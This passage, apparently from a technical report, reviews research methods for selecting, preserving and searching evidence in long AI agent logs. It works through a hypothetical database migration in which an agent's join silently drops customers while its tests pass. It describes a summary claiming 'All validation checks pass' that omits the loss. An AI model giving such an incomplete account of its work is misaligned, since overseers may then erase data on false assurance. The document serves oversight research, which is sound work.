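To measure what the selection contributes, Zhang and colleagues replaced the selected steps with the same number of evenly spaced excerpts and hid cues about where the excerpts came from. The table shows the results for 200 runs.

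| Share of runs in which the decisive step was | Evenly spaced excerpts | RCTA's selection |
|---|---|---|
| Among the initially selected steps | 19.5% | 51.0% |
| Among the steps after adding instructions | 37.5% | 63.0% |
| In the evidence for the final answer | 25.5% | 38.5% |
| The model's final answer | 22.0% | 28.0% |

With the selection, the share of runs whose initial records included the decisive step rose by 31.5 points, but final accuracy rose by only 6 points. A summarizer could likewise receive the record of the join without recognizing its importance.

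Removing the earlier instructions lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, removing the comparison procedure by 3.0, and removing the final checks by 1.5. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the four components had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. But the researchers estimate that the test could reliably detect only differences of about 9 or 10 points or more, so smaller effects may be real.

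An exploratory analysis suggests that earlier instructions help mainly when they contain the error. In 41 runs where they did, accuracy was 51.2% with the added instructions and 24.4% without them. In 39 other runs from the same teams, accuracy was 28.2% with or without them. The migration has only one agent, so this part of RCTA would probably help little there.

### Keeping the original wording

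A system can find the right steps and then lose the evidence by rewriting them. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about agents moving around a simulated grid. A model was right 46% of the time when it received the exact steps that contained the answer, but 27–37% of the time when it received notes that four memory systems had made from those steps.

The memory system Mem0 extracted four facts from a short text in which a man gives his name, job and favorite food and mentions his dog, but none from 15 turns of an agent's log. The researchers explain that Mem0's instructions suit facts about people, and that it treated details such as "toilet 1" as noise.

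Their own system, AMA-Agent, uses a prompt that requires word-for-word copies of commands, code, file paths, table names, numbers, computed results and error messages, and lets the model summarize the rest. For the migration log, this would keep the join command and both row counts, provided the model identifies call 140 as a key step.

*MESA* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same prompt but also keeps the original steps in several searchable forms. On questions from *AMA-Bench*, the small open model Qwen3-32B scored 57.7% with the notes alone and 48.2% with passages from the raw log. It scored 63.7% with all five kinds of record and 65.1% with a selection suited to each question.

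The raw passages probably did worse because a keyword search returned at most three of them per question, and their exact wording doesn't help if the search misses the right step. Neither study tested the copying rule on its own, so its contribution is unknown.

A system can also keep every step and shorten only the long parts. *TraceSIR* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides each step into the agent's thought, its action and the result, and shortens any of these that exceeds 100 words or 1,000 characters. The forty lines of error text at call 60 would shrink, while the short row count at call 140 would stay the same. This could reduce salience bias. But the join command might exceed the limit, and shortening it could remove the detail that the join keeps only matching customers.

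TraceSIR then diagnoses each run, writes a report on all of them and appends the structured logs of the runs it cites. Experts compared its reports with Claude Code's for three sets of 50 failed runs, using two models for each set. On average, TraceSIR's reports scored 9.7 points higher on a 100-point scale. That average comes from only six pairs of reports, and the researchers didn't test the system without the shortening.

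TrajAudit, by Wang and colleagues, is more selective. It replaces results that seem irrelevant to the failure with placeholders, keeps code changes and signs of errors, and lets the model retrieve the hidden text. The row count at call 140 doesn't look like an error, so TrajAudit might hide it, and the model would then need a cue to retrieve it.

### Searching the log

A model can also look for evidence step by step instead of receiving a fixed selection. *SAFARI* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a model tools to read and search parts of a log, along with a short-term memory for what it finds. This lets the model investigate a log longer than its context window.

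Search seems to help most when the log is long. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) describes a method that keeps looking for evidence against its current explanation. On the two benchmarks with the longest logs, this method did better than asking the model to reconsider. The first attempt had already covered most of the evidence on two benchmarks with shorter logs.

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues give more direct evidence that search tools help. AMA-Agent first retrieves steps that resemble the question. It can then follow links between steps or write code to search the whole log. Without these tools, its accuracy fell from 57% to 44%. Its instructions require it to write code for any question about how many times something happened, because counting only the retrieved steps would undercount.

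Search can also preserve original records. In *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), a coding agent searches stored runs and returns the positions of useful passages. A program discards invalid positions and copies the original content for another model to read. But the agent starts with short summaries of the runs, so a poor summary could keep it from opening the right run.

These methods all start from a question or a known failure, but a request to summarize the migration includes neither. The model might search for "error" and find only the failed connection.

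### The migration log

Suppose the company writes four rules for its migration logs.

| Rule | What it selects | Does it reveal the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero exit code | The failed connection at call 60 and some mistyped commands | No, the join ran normally |
| Deleted data | Some temporary tables | No, the join deleted nothing |
| Failed or missing tests | Nothing | No, the agent ran tests and they passed |
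| Fewer rows than in the source table | Calls 12 and 140 | Yes, 490,000 is less than 500,000 |

To apply the last rule, the company must know which tables correspond, and their names may differ between the old and new databases. It can list the pairs in advance or ask a model to match them. A simpler rule collects every row count with its table name and call number, and leaves the comparison to the model. Sixty counts at 25 tokens each would take 1,500 tokens.

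The row counts show that customers are missing but not why. The full record of call 140 also contains the join command. A model can infer from that command that customers without a region were dropped. The model might also select other useful steps, such as one where the agent examined the list of regions.

If the rules and the model together select 40 calls, the model that writes the summary reads about 40,000 tokens instead of 300,000. It still has to reduce them by a factor of 100, so it could mention the failed connection and omit the join. To prevent this, the company can require a sentence for every unexplained drop in row counts, with links to both records.

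The summary might then say, "The new table has 10,000 fewer customers than the old one (calls 12 and 140)." A program can confirm that both calls exist, that the customer counts appear in them and that the subtraction is right. The manager can open the two records without reading the rest of the log.

### What a link can show

A link from a claim to a record lets a reader check where the claim came from, but the record may not support it. RCTA's checker, for example, accepts quoted text if it matches the cited instruction or shares enough words with it. Zhang and colleagues note that passing this check doesn't establish that the instruction contains the error. Their full set of checks raised the share of valid outputs from 89% to 97%, but changed whether the chosen step was correct in only three of 200 runs.

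Links also don't show what a summary omits. "All validation checks pass" could link correctly to every check, and the manager would still erase the old database. To find the omission, someone has to compare the summary with the selected records, or with the log itself if the selection also missed the join. A program can do part of this by listing every selected record that the summary never cites.

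### False alarms and bias in the rules

A rule that works in tests can produce too many warnings in real use. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's rules found all 48 problems planted in synthetic logs and raised no false alarms on the clean ones. But in real sessions, a rule meant to detect excessive tool use also flagged runs where using many tools was justified.

The row-count rule would have a similar problem. Migrations often create smaller tables on purpose, for instance by removing duplicates or keeping only active customers. If 15 tables are smaller for good reasons, the rule produces 16 warnings, and only the one for the 2% loss at call 140 matters. At one sentence each, the warnings would fill the whole migration summary. Ignoring differences below 5% might remove many false alarms, but it would also hide that loss.

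The company could have the model explain the expected differences and report only the rest, but the model might wrongly treat the missing customers as expected. For a decision as serious as erasing a database, a longer report is probably better. It could begin with the unexplained losses, group the routine warnings, and put the original records in an appendix.

Rules for extracting evidence can also be biased. When the model proposes more than 80 steps, RCTA's program prioritizes possible symptoms over possible causes and breaks ties in favor of earlier steps. These rules introduce both a salience bias and a position bias, though they affect which records the model receives and not directly which one it chooses. A programmer could find both rules in the code and change them, for instance by keeping some steps from every part of the log.

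The model's own suggestions are harder to inspect, because the reasons for them aren't written in code. But the list of selected steps shows at which stage a step was left out. If call 140 isn't on the list, the company needs to improve the selection. If it is on the list but not in the summary, the problem is in the writing.
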